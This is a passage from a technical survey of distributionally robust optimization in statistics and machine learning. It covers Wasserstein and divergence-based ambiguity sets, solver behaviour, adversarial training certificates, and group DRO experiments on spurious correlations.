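Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested their method on an artificial market with ten assets, whose average yearly returns range from 3 to 30 percent. The assets with higher returns are also riskier. The investor minimizes her average loss plus ten times her average loss in the worst fifth of cases (CVaR). This objective changes by at most 1 + 10/0.2 = 51 per unit of portfolio return. They measured distance as the sum of the changes in the ten returns, so the robust method adds to the objective 51ε times the largest share she holds in any one asset. When the radius ε is large, she therefore divides her money equally.

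For each sample size of 30, 300 and 3,000 returns, they drew 200 training sets and calculated how every portfolio would do under the true distribution. As the radius grew, performance improved up to a point and then worsened. They also chose the radius without using the true distribution, by trying several values on held-out data. The resulting portfolios tended to do better than those from the plain sample average or from a robust method based on a statistical test of fit. The sample-average method also overestimated how well its portfolios would do. When they chose the radius so that the worst-case estimate would cover the true result 90 or 75 percent of the time, the estimate covered it noticeably more often than intended.

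The experiment shows that the method can correct for a small sample, but it doesn't test protection against distribution shift, because the returns used for evaluation came from the same distribution as the training data. Since the method amounts to a penalty on the largest holding, a fairer comparison would also have included other simple penalties or a fixed limit on each holding.

The logistic regression paper reports a simulation and tests on three public data sets. A reviewer, whose comments the machine learning conference NIPS published with the paper, observed that the robust method was essentially as accurate as its competitors on real data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues responded with new results on pairs of handwritten digits. The robust version lets the opponent change the data points' classes, with κ fixed at 1 in advance.

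| Digits | Accuracy (%), no penalty | Accuracy, usual penalty | Accuracy, robust | CVaR of loss, no penalty | CVaR, usual penalty | CVaR, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 97.8 | 98.0 | **98.6** | 3.9 | 0.7 | **0.4** |
| 4 and 9 | 93.7 | 94.6 | **95.1** | 8.7 | 1.4 | **1.1** |
| 5 and 6 | 94.9 | 95.7 | **96.7** | 14.1 | 1.3 | **0.8** |

The robust method was 0.5 to 1 percentage point more accurate than the usual penalized method, and its loss on the worst cases was 21 to 43 percent lower. The reply gives no sample sizes or standard errors for these figures, so it's hard to tell how much of the accuracy gain is due to chance. The larger reduction in loss on the worst cases fits the purpose of the label term. Fitting 1,000 training cases took 9.2 seconds with the robust method and 4.2 seconds with the penalized one.

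### The distance is an assumption

Another reviewer asked how to choose the norm, since the paper had used a different one in each of its three experiments. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues reran the experiments with one norm and found no noticeable change, but they conceded that choosing a good distance is a difficult problem in itself. The choice can still matter a great deal. For example, recording a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms makes every change in it a thousand times as large, so the opponent can hardly move that feature.

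The decision also depends on which values are possible and on whether the radius limits the average move or every move. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) contrasts the usual distance with the *type-∞* distance, which counts the longest distance that any probability has to travel. In a type-∞ ball, the opponent can't send a sliver of probability to a million customers. The table shows the baker's largest expected loss at a radius of three customers:

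| Ambiguity set | 10 loaves | 20 loaves | 30 loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average move of at most 3, any number of customers | **€16.50** | €18.50 | €26.50 |
| Average move of at most 3, never more than 30 customers | €16.50 | **€15.50** | €20.50 |
| Every move at most 3, any number of customers | €16.50 | **€13.70** | €20.80 |

She bakes 10 loaves with the first set and 20 with either of the others, and she can't tell from her notebook which set is right. Kuhn and colleagues also mention Sinkhorn ambiguity sets, a variant that adds an entropy term to the travel cost. The entropy term spreads the worst distribution smoothly around the data instead of concentrating it on a few points.

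### What a new reading of an old penalty is worth

A sceptic can point out that statisticians were already using penalized logistic regression and the square-root lasso. These methods can be explained with a Wasserstein ball, just as Xu and colleagues explained the support vector machine with an opponent, but the fitted model is the same. An analyst who tries several penalties on held-out data will do equally well without knowing the explanation.

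Defenders answer that the interpretation helps to set the penalty. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with, say, 95 percent probability, provided that extreme values are rare enough. However, they find this radius too cautious in practice, partly because it shrinks slowly with more data when there are many uncertain quantities. They recommend choosing the radius by resampling or with held-out data instead, which concedes much of the sceptic's point.

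Blanchet and colleagues improve on this by choosing the smallest radius at which the ball contains, with a given probability, some distribution for which the true weights are the best ones. The ball doesn't need to contain the true distribution itself. The baker could use the same reasoning to estimate average demand. If her notebook's average is off by one customer, shifting every recorded morning by one customer produces a distribution with the correct average, even if its shape is wrong. With 100 mornings and a standard deviation of 5.4 customers, the error in her average is below about 1.05 customers 95 percent of the time, so she can use that as the radius.

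This lets an analyst calculate the penalty for a square-root lasso or a logistic regression without fitting the model many times for cross-validation. Like any radius calculated from the data, this one protects against an unlucky sample but not against a distribution shift. An analyst who expects a shift can at least state the radius in the units of her measurements. If she knows that a replacement thermometer reads half a degree differently on average, for example, she can set the radius to half a degree.

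## How distributional robustness entered machine learning

A radius calculated from the data shrinks as the sample grows. That suited most operations researchers, who wanted protection against an unlucky sample. Machine learning researchers began adopting distributionally robust optimization around 2014. They often had plenty of data but expected their models to encounter kinds of cases that were rare in it, so they kept the radius fixed regardless of sample size. They also needed algorithms that could handle millions of cases, and later neural networks, whose loss isn't convex.

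### An unknown test distribution

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its own patients, and a second hospital with older patients wants to use it. If the developers have records from the second hospital, they can give more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) argue in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that developers usually don't know the new distribution before they release a model, and can't collect data from it.

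Two papers from 2014 treated this problem as a game. Wen, Yu and Greiner let an opponent choose the weights on the training cases, and showed that reweighting matters when the model can't represent the true relationship. For example, if a patient's risk rises in a straight line with age, a line fitted to young patients also fits old ones, but if the relationship is curved, the best line depends on which ages get the most weight. Liu and Ziebart assumed that the new inputs are known and let the opponent choose any label probabilities that matched averages in the training data. Their classifier becomes less confident where training cases are scarce.

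Duchi and Namkoong prove a related result for φ-divergence sets. If a linear model is correct and its noise is symmetric with a single peak, the same coefficients minimize both the average squared error and its worst case over any such set. Optimizing for the worst case then has no benefit and may make the estimate less precise.

### Why a small batch understates the worst case

Standard training updates the model using a few randomly drawn cases at a time, called a *mini-batch*. It computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss on those cases rises fastest) and moves the model a small step the other way. On average, the batch's gradient equals the gradient on the full data, so for convex losses the number of gradients needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the data set.

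The gradient of a worst-case loss is $\sum_i q_i^*\nabla\ell_i$, where $q_i^*$ is the probability that the worst distribution assigns to case $i$. That probability depends on how the case's loss compares with all the others, so an exact gradient step requires the loss on every case. If the solver computes the worst distribution within a mini-batch, its estimate of the worst-case loss is too low on average.

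The model in the earlier example has a loss of 0.1 on nine tenths of cases and 1.0 on the rest, so its average loss over the worst quarter is 0.46. In a batch of four, the worst quarter is the single worst case. Its loss is 1.0 with probability $1-0.9^4$, or 34 percent, and 0.1 otherwise, so the batch estimate averages 0.41. It averages 0.44 for a batch of eight and 0.46, to two decimals, for a batch of 40.

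The dual formula shows why the error always has the same sign. It expresses the worst-case loss as the minimum, over a number η, of an average over cases. For any fixed η, the batch average equals the full-data average in expectation. But each batch uses the η that minimizes its own average, so the mean of these minima can't exceed the minimum for the full data.

Namkoong and Duchi proposed a stochastic solver for chi-square sets in 2016, after finding that stochastic gradient steps on the dual formula failed to converge in practice. Their method updates the model and the opponent's weights together. For $N$ cases, radius ρ and accuracy ε, it needs on the order of $(1+\rho N)/\varepsilon^2$ gradients. If the radius shrinks like $1/N$, this is the same order as for ERM. If the radius is fixed at 1 or more, the guarantee is worse than that of a method that uses all the data at every step.

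Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, removed the dependence on $N$ for convex losses by allowing a bounded error in each batch estimate. For the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases (CVaR), a batch of $n$ cases gives an error at most of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. The batch must therefore grow with the desired accuracy, but not with the data set. For a chi-square set of radius $\rho$, their method needs on the order of $\rho/\varepsilon^3$ gradients to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. With a million cases, $\rho = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about a million gradients, compared with ten billion for the full-data method, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

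Levy and colleagues tested their solvers on linear models for digits and for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They believed the ImageNet problem was the largest DRO problem anyone had solved. The solvers needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than the full-data method, and the batch error was already negligible with ten cases per batch. The team also built an estimator that avoids this error almost entirely by combining many small batches with an occasional large one. It has better guarantees, but its gradients are noisier, and it did worse in practice than ordinary batches with well-chosen settings.

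### Better accuracy without any shift

Some machine learning results kept a radius that shrinks as the sample grows. Duchi and Namkoong's 2016 variance-based method, for example, uses a chi-square ball whose radius is proportional to $1/n$ to lower the expected loss on new cases from the same distribution.

In the constructed example where it beats ERM, a quantity is 0 with a small probability δ and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1. The task is to pick the number θ with the smallest average distance from the quantity, with each loss measured relative to the loss at θ = 0. The right answer is 0, where the relative loss is always zero. At θ = 1 the average loss is only δ, but individual losses are 1 or −1. If slightly more than half the sample equals 1, ERM picks 1, while the robust method penalizes the variation in the losses and stays near 0.

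With $\delta=1/\sqrt n$ and at least 20 cases, ERM's excess loss is at least $1/\sqrt n$ in at least about 9 percent of samples. The robust method's excess loss is at most $45\,(\log n)/n$ with high probability. This bound falls below $1/\sqrt n$ only at about 330,000 cases, so the proof shows an advantage only for very large samples. In the paper's three experiments, the robust method outperformed ERM mainly on the harder problems, where losses vary most.

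### Users who leave

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) sought to protect unlabelled groups of users. Speech recognizers, for example, have high overall accuracy but make more errors on minority accents, and developers often don't know each user's accent. Badly served users also tend to leave, so the next model trains on less of their data and may serve them even worse.

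In their model of this feedback loop, group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users in one round and $\lambda_k\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$ in the next. Here $R_k$ is the group's expected loss, $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of its users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of new users.

ERM can be unstable even when it starts out fair. Suppose users of one group want the value −1 and users of the other want 1, the loss is the squared distance from the model's answer, and a group with average loss $R$ keeps a share $e^{-R}$ of its users. With equal groups, ERM answers 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. If the second group becomes 1 percent larger than normal and the first 1 percent smaller, ERM's answer moves to 0.01. This lowers the second group's loss and raises the first's, each by about 0.02. After one round, the imbalance has grown by a factor of $3/e$, or about 1.1. It keeps growing until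 the answer is close to 1 and the first group is poorly served.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimizing the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball large enough to contain every group's distribution. Reweighting the data to match a group with share $\alpha$ gives no case a weight above $1/\alpha$. Since the weights average 1, their average square is at most $1/\alpha$, so a radius of $1/\alpha-1$ is enough. For a group that makes up 10 percent of the data, this radius is 9. Hashimoto and colleagues use $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is 81, so their training is more cautious than needed to cover the group.

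The dual formula makes this a small change to ordinary training. For a suitable η, training minimizes the average of $\max(\ell-\eta,0)^2$, so cases with a loss below η contribute nothing and those with the largest losses get the most weight.

The bound also has to hold in later rounds, when the groups may have shrunk. Suppose the two groups receive equal numbers of new users, at most 90 percent of any group's users stay, and each group starts with more than 20 percent of all users. If at least 75 percent of each group's users stay in one round, no group falls below 20 percent in the next. So the bound keeps holding if the worst-case loss is always low enough to keep 75 percent of each group's users. According to the paper, developers can rarely check this condition in practice.

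In a simulation with two groups of points and a linear classifier, ERM classified both groups well at first, but in most runs the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. The robust classifier kept minority accuracy at about 80 percent, and at 75 percent when the minority was only 1 percent of the data.

In the second experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues trained text-completion systems on 366,361 tweets, using five different mixtures of African-American English and Standard-American English. They paid 1,000 crowd workers to retype ten tweets each with one of the systems, then asked how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. They used the answers to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink. With robust training, the minority group's median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay rose from 0.7 to 0.85. The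 other group's results fell slightly.

The workers represented a group by retyping its tweets, whatever dialect they used themselves, and the experiment didn't measure whether users left over time. It supports the claim that robust training makes the system more useful for minority text, but gives only indirect evidence about the feedback loop. Workers seem to have valued completed slang more than completed common words, a preference the training loss doesn't capture. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method to decide on loans or admissions, because it gives more weight to high-loss cases, which may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

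### Handwritten and typewritten digits

Duchi and Namkoong tested the fixed-radius approach on real data. They trained digit classifiers on 60,000 images, nearly all handwritten, and tested them on typewritten digits. The classifiers were linear and used features from a neural network already trained in the ordinary way. The chi-square radius was large enough for the opponent to put all the weight on 1 percent of the cases. The table gives percentage error rates on the typewritten digits.

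| Typewritten share of training data | All digits, ERM | All digits, robust | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.35 | **16.78** | 30.12 | **25.98** |
| 0.17 | 11.05 | **9.48** | 19.00 | **10.83** |
| 1 | 6.01 | **5.18** | 10.73 | **5.81** |
| 10 | 2.10 | **0.61** | 3.44 | **0.59** |

Robust training increased the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 percentage points. It helped least when the training data contained no typewritten digits, and the error on the digit 6 then rose from 35.6 to 38.4 percent. This fits the general objection that reweighting can only emphasize cases in the data. With as few as ten typewritten images of each digit (0.17 percent), the error on the digit 9 fell by almost half.

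In a second test, linear models predicted the rate of violent crime in communities. The robust model's median error was similar to or slightly higher than that of models with standard penalties, but its largest errors were much smaller. In a third test, classifiers had to recognize 120 breeds of dog. The right breed was among the robust classifier's five guesses for 38 percent of images, compared with 28 percent for ERM. On the hardest breed, the figures were 17 and 3 percent. Since average accuracy improved too, Duchi and Namkoong suspect that part of the gain came from regularization. The dog experiment is therefore weak evidence that the method protects rare groups.

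### How much more data robustness needs

Protection against larger shifts can require far more data. Duchi and Namkoong measure this for divergences whose φ grows like $t^k$ for large weights $t$, with $k>1$. A smaller $k$ makes large weights cheaper, so the ball contains more extreme distributions. For losses between 0 and some maximum $M$, they prove that the decision trained on $n$ cases has a worst-case loss within about

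$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}$$

of the best possible, up to constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove a matching lower bound, so for some problems no method can do better.

| $k$ | $k_*$ | Error shrinks like | Data needed to cut the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (chi-square) | 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | 3 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times as much |
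| 1.25 | 5 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 100,000 times as much |

For $k\ge 2$ the rate is the usual $n^{-1/2}$, so a fixed chi-square ball doesn't worsen the dependence on $n$, though a larger radius increases the constant.

The slow rates come from rare events. Suppose the loss is $M$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. For small $p$, the worst-case loss is roughly a constant times $Mp^{1/k_*}$. If $p$ is one in a million, a sample of a million cases has about a 37 percent chance of containing no such case. A decision-maker who sees none can't tell whether $p$ is one in a million or zero, but the worst-case losses for those two values differ by about 0.001$M$ for $k=2$, 0.01$M$ for $k=1.5$ and 0.06$M$ for $k=1.25$, each times a constant.

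These guarantees are for the least favourable problem. If the worst-case loss varies smoothly with the model's parameters, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in large samples for any $k$ above 1.

### Small changes to a network's inputs

Neural networks can misclassify an image after a change too small for people to notice. The usual defence is *adversarial training*, in which the developer searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and trains on the altered version. Finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged). The search may therefore miss it, and a network that withstands every change the search finds can still fail on others.

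Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, started from a Wasserstein ball instead. The solver normally adjusts the price of distance in the dual formula to match the radius, but they fixed it in advance at γ and charged it on squared distance. Each training step takes a case $z_i$, searches for the $z$ that maximizes

$$\ell(z)-\gamma\|z-z_i\|^2$$

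and updates the network on the altered case.

If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the penalty bends this expression downwards more than the loss can bend it upwards, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. For example, with the loss $z^2$, a data point at 1 and γ = 2, the expression is $z^2-2(z-1)^2$, which peaks at $z=2$ with a value of 2. If γ is 1 or less, the expression grows without limit.

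For any radius ρ, now a limit on the average squared distance, the method gives a certificate:

$$\max_{P:\,W(P_{\text{true}},P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_z\big\{\ell(z)-\gamma\|z-z_i\|^2\big\}+\text{an error term}$$

In the example, the case moves a squared distance of 1, so for ρ = 1 the formula without the error term gives 2 + 2 = 4, exactly the loss at $z=2$. For ρ = 0.25 it gives 2.5, while the true worst case is $1.5^2=2.25$. The certificate holds at every radius but is tight only near the distance that the training cases moved.

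The certificate bounds the average loss under changes to the features, not the labels, that are small on average, so an attacker could still cause an error on a particular image. It also needs a smooth loss, so Sinha and colleagues replaced ReLUs with smooth units. A smaller γ allows larger changes, but the search may then again miss the worst case, and the method becomes a heuristic like the others. Even at the γ they used on handwritten digits, the single-peak condition held for only 98 percent of the training images.

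Sinha and colleagues found that their network withstood imperceptible attacks as well as or better than networks trained with other defences, but did worse against large attacks. Every method classified at least 99 percent of unaltered digits correctly. Training their network took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training.

### What was lost without convexity

With a convex loss, a solver can find the model with the smallest worst-case loss. For neural networks, Sinha and colleagues prove only that training approaches a stationary point, where no small step improves the objective to first order. Another network might still have a much lower worst-case loss.

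How much of the guarantee remains depends on the set of distributions the opponent can choose from. If the opponent can only reweight the training examples, the worst case over the training data depends only on their losses, so a solver can compute it exactly for any network. When the opponent can move the inputs, an incomplete search may return a value below the true worst case, which would not be a guarantee.

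Extending either number from the training data to new cases is also harder for large networks. The error term in the certificate grows with the variety of models the network can represent, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it may make the bound too large for security-critical uses. They left this term out when they plotted the certificate against test results. The alternative is to compute the bound on a test set, where it covers changes to those test cases.

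Researchers now apply the same sets to language models. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Xu and colleagues modify direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. Preferences differ between regions and change over time, so they replace the average loss over the pairs with the worst case over a Kullback-Leibler or Wasserstein ball. They use approximations to make training manageable at the scale of language models.

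## Training for the worst of several known groups

A divergence ball treats all reweightings of the same size equally, although a developer may be worried about only one of them. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on 4,795 photographs of birds, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land. A classifier can do well on average by relying on the background, but it then fails on those 56.

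Suppose the developer expects waterbirds on land to be more common in use than in the training data. With a chi-square radius of 1, the opponent can raise their share from 1.2 percent to at most 12 percent, which is too little to cover the shift that matters. Covering the case where every photograph shows one requires a radius of about 85. A ball that large also contains the even distribution over any other 56 images, including the 56 blurriest or 56 with wrong labels, so training must also guard against implausible shifts.

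*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) instead relies on the developer to list the groups she cares about. It then minimizes the model's worst expected loss over all mixtures of those groups, however uneven.

### When free reweighting changes nothing

Classification gives another reason to restrict the opponent. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that the classifier with the lowest error rate on the training distribution also has the lowest worst-case error rate over any φ-divergence ball, unless that worst case is already 100 percent. This is the classification version of Hu and Hong's result about failure probabilities. Every error counts the same, so the opponent can only shift probability from correct cases to wrong ones. With a chi-square radius of 1, an error rate $e$ becomes $e+\sqrt{e(1-e)}$,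 so 5 percent becomes 27, 10 percent becomes 40, and the classifiers stay in the same order.

Developers train with a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, and with such a loss robust training does make a difference. But Hu and colleagues show that, for two classes, any model that robust training can settle on is also one that ordinary training can settle on with a steeper loss. A steeper loss penalizes badly misclassified cases more heavily, which makes training more sensitive to outliers.

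Their remedy gives all training cases in a group the same weight. The user defines the groups, for example by class, subcategory, or time and place of collection, and the opponent may change only the groups' shares, within a divergence limit. In 12 comparisons with linear classifiers, this lowered the worst-case error over such changes 11 times. On a letter-recognition task, that error fell from 36.6 percent under ERM to 22.5 percent, while the average error rose from 14.3 to 19.3 percent. Reweighting cases individually did worse than ERM in nine of the 12 comparisons. The test favoured the grouped method because it used the same groups and divergence limit as the training.

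### Sources, regimes and topics

In 2008 Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh had already considered a developer who has one trained model for each of several known data sources and must make predictions on an unknown mixture of those sources. A fixed blend of the models can fail. Suppose the baker has a weekday forecast of 10 customers and a weekend forecast of 30, and each is right on its own days. Their average, 20, is wrong by 10 every day. Mansour and his co-authors instead weight each model for each case by how probable that case is under the model's source, so on a Tuesday only the weekday forecast counts.

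If each model has a loss of at most ε on its own source, some version of this rule has a loss barely above ε on every mixture. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) shows this for regression, and *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) extends the approach to sources where one input can have several correct outputs. The rule requires the probability of each case under each source, which is hard to estimate for data such as photographs.

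Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, look for a single linear model that works in every group when the groups follow different relationships. They maximize the smallest *explained variance*, the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting the average. In their example, the outcome is $x_1+\eta x_2$, where the features are independent with variance 1 and η varies evenly across groups from −4 to 6. The best model for the pooled data, $x_1+x_2$, explains a variance of 2η, so it is worse than predicting the average wherever η is negative. The maximin model, $x_1$ alone, explains a variance of 1 in every group.

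In general, the maximin coefficients are the weighted average of the groups' coefficients that is closest to zero, where distance is measured by the size of the resulting predictions. Adding another group can therefore only move the model closer to zero or leave it unchanged. If some weighted average is exactly zero, the model predicts zero for every input, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard as a warning that an ordinary regression on such data would be misleading.

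Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, applied the idea to models that predict text. They measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to choose among. A model trained on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp had a perplexity of 32 on such reviews. When news made up 90 percent of the training text, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

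Minimizing the average loss over the worst share of sentences (CVaR) did not solve this, because the worst sentences include ungrammatical ones. Oren and colleagues instead let the opponent choose among topics found with a standard clustering method. Some topics are harder to predict than others for any model, and the opponent concentrated almost entirely on long news stories. The researchers therefore subtracted from each topic's loss the loss of a simple model fitted to that topic alone. Perplexity then fell by 5.5 points on Yelp reviews, about half of the increase the news had caused, and by 4 points on hotel reviews, which the training data didn't contain.

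### The objective and the algorithm

Group DRO as Sagawa and colleagues define it puts no limit on how far the groups' shares may change. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss of the model with parameters θ on group $g$, and let the opponent choose shares $q_g$ that add up to one:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and the opponent reaches that term by putting all the weight on the worst group. A group's size doesn't affect this maximum, so waterbirds on land determine it if their average loss is the highest, even if they are rare.

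To train a network, Sagawa and colleagues update the opponent and the model in turn:

1. Draw a group at random, with equal probabilities, and then a training case from that group.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that case, multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to one.
3. Move the model a small step downhill on the case's loss, with the step multiplied by the group's weight.

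Suppose the model is a single number. The correct answer is 0 for nine tenths of the cases and 1 for the rest, and the loss is the squared distance. ERM gives 0.1, so the losses of the two groups are 0.01 and 0.81. Training starts from 0.1 with equal group weights, η = 1 and a model step of 0.2, and uses both groups in every round to keep the arithmetic simple.

In the first round, the weights become 0.5 × $e^{0.01}$ = 0.505 and 0.5 × $e^{0.81}$ = 1.124, which rescale to 0.31 and 0.69. The slopes of the two losses at 0.1 are 0.2 and −1.8, so the weighted slope is 0.31 × 0.2 − 0.69 × 1.8 = −1.18. The model moves up by 0.2 × 1.18 to 0.34. The second round works the same way.

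| Round | Answer at the start | Loss, common group | Loss, rare group | New weight, common | New weight, rare | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

At 0.5 both groups have a loss of 0.25, which is the lowest possible worst-group loss. The algorithm doesn't stop there, because the weight on the rare group is still too high. The next round moves the answer to 0.60, after which the weights swing back and the answer settles at 0.5. Because the answer can overshoot in this way, the guarantee applies to the average of all the models visited along the way. For convex losses, the averaged model's worst-group loss approaches the best possible one at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. There is no such guarantee for neural networks. Training them this way takes less than 5 percent longer than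 usual. An earlier method by Oren and colleagues put all of the opponent's weight on the topics with the highest past losses, which Sagawa and colleagues found could be unstable.

In the example, a developer who knew the final weights, one half each, could have fixed them in advance and trained in the ordinary way. With a convex loss such weights always exist because the game has a saddle point, but with neural networks they may not. Suppose only three models are available, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. Group DRO picks the third because it has the lowest worst-group loss. Ordinary training with fixed weights never picks the third, because one of the other two always has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, below the third's 0.6.

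### Birds, hair colour and negation

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three data sets, each with a *spurious correlation*, meaning that a cue unrelated to the task predicts the class in most training cases. They formed one group for each combination of class and cue.

- **Waterbirds.** The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, so that 95 percent of the waterbirds appear over water and 95 percent of the landbirds over land.
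- **CelebA.** The task is to recognize blond hair in 162,770 photos of celebrities. The cue is gender, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- **MultiNLI.** The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The cue is a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions. Of the 206,175 training pairs, only 1,521 combine a negation word with a sentence that follows.

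They took networks already trained on other data, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and trained them further on each task. The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Standard" means the usual settings, with training continued until the network fits nearly every training case.

| Data set | Regularization | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
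| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | **76.9** |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | **84.6** |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | **86.0** |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | **86.7** |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | **88.3** |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | **66.4** |
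| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | **77.7** |

Under standard settings, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds, because a network that fits every training case leaves the opponent no loss to reweight. With strong regularization, its worst-group accuracy was far higher than ERM's. Part of the gap in those rows comes from ERM getting worse, because a model that can't fit every case loses accuracy on the smallest group first.

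In the fairer comparison, where each method uses its best settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7 percent for ERM and 91.4 percent for group DRO on Waterbirds, 47.8 and 88.9 on CelebA, and 66.4 and 77.7 on MultiNLI. Group DRO's average accuracy was between 1.4 and 3.5 points lower than ERM's. Sampling every group equally often came close to group DRO on the two image datasets.

Later results show smaller gains from group DRO. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results from a 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 69.1 percent with ERM and 78.6 percent with group DRO, a gain about a third as large as the original. On CelebA, the figures were 62.6 and 89.0 percent.

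### A handicap for small groups

Equal training losses don't produce equal test losses. In the strongly penalized Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test cases than on training cases for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of this gap to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

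Here $n_g$ is the number of training cases in the group, and the developer chooses $C$ by trying several values on held-out cases. On Waterbirds, the best value was $C=2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the group with 56 images and 0.03 to the loss of a group with 3,500. The opponent then keeps its weight on the small group until that group's training loss is about 0.23 lower than the large group's.

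The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 percent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. With $C=4$, accuracy on Waterbirds rose for the small groups and fell for the large ones. The same term would have no effect in ERM, because it only adds a constant to the average loss.

### What the largest group loss guarantees

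If the largest group loss on the training data is 0.1, the average loss is at most 0.1 on every mixture of these training groups. With two classes and the logistic loss, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69, so no mixture has an error rate above 0.1/0.69, or 14.5 percent. This holds for any trained network, even if the algorithm did not find the best one, because the developer can compute each group's loss.

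The guarantee doesn't extend to new cases, as the 15-point gap on waterbirds shows, or to groups that the developer failed to list. For example, a group with an average loss of 0.2 may have a loss of 2 on a tenth of its cases and no loss on the rest, and the opponent can't single out that tenth. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of cases within each group stays the same.

A roughly correct list of groups can still help. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without giving the algorithm gender labels. Instead, they gave it a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, and four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent when the algorithm had the right groups and 37.8 percent under ERM.

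### Groups that nobody has labelled

Developers often lack group labels or can't afford to collect them. Researchers have proposed many ways to infer them. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary model, then trains again with more weight on the cases the first model got wrong. SSA infers the groups using a small labelled validation set, then applies group DRO. GIC compares the training data with a reference data set to find the spurious cue. Other methods cluster the network's internal representations of the cases.

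Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, list these worst-group accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Group labels for training cases | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| GIC | No | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| SSA | No | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | **90.6** | 89.3 |

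The best of these methods nearly match group DRO, but they usually still need group labels for held-out cases, because developers choose a method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on those cases. Using a model's errors to find groups also brings back the problem that motivated named groups, since a mislabeled case looks like a member of a neglected group.

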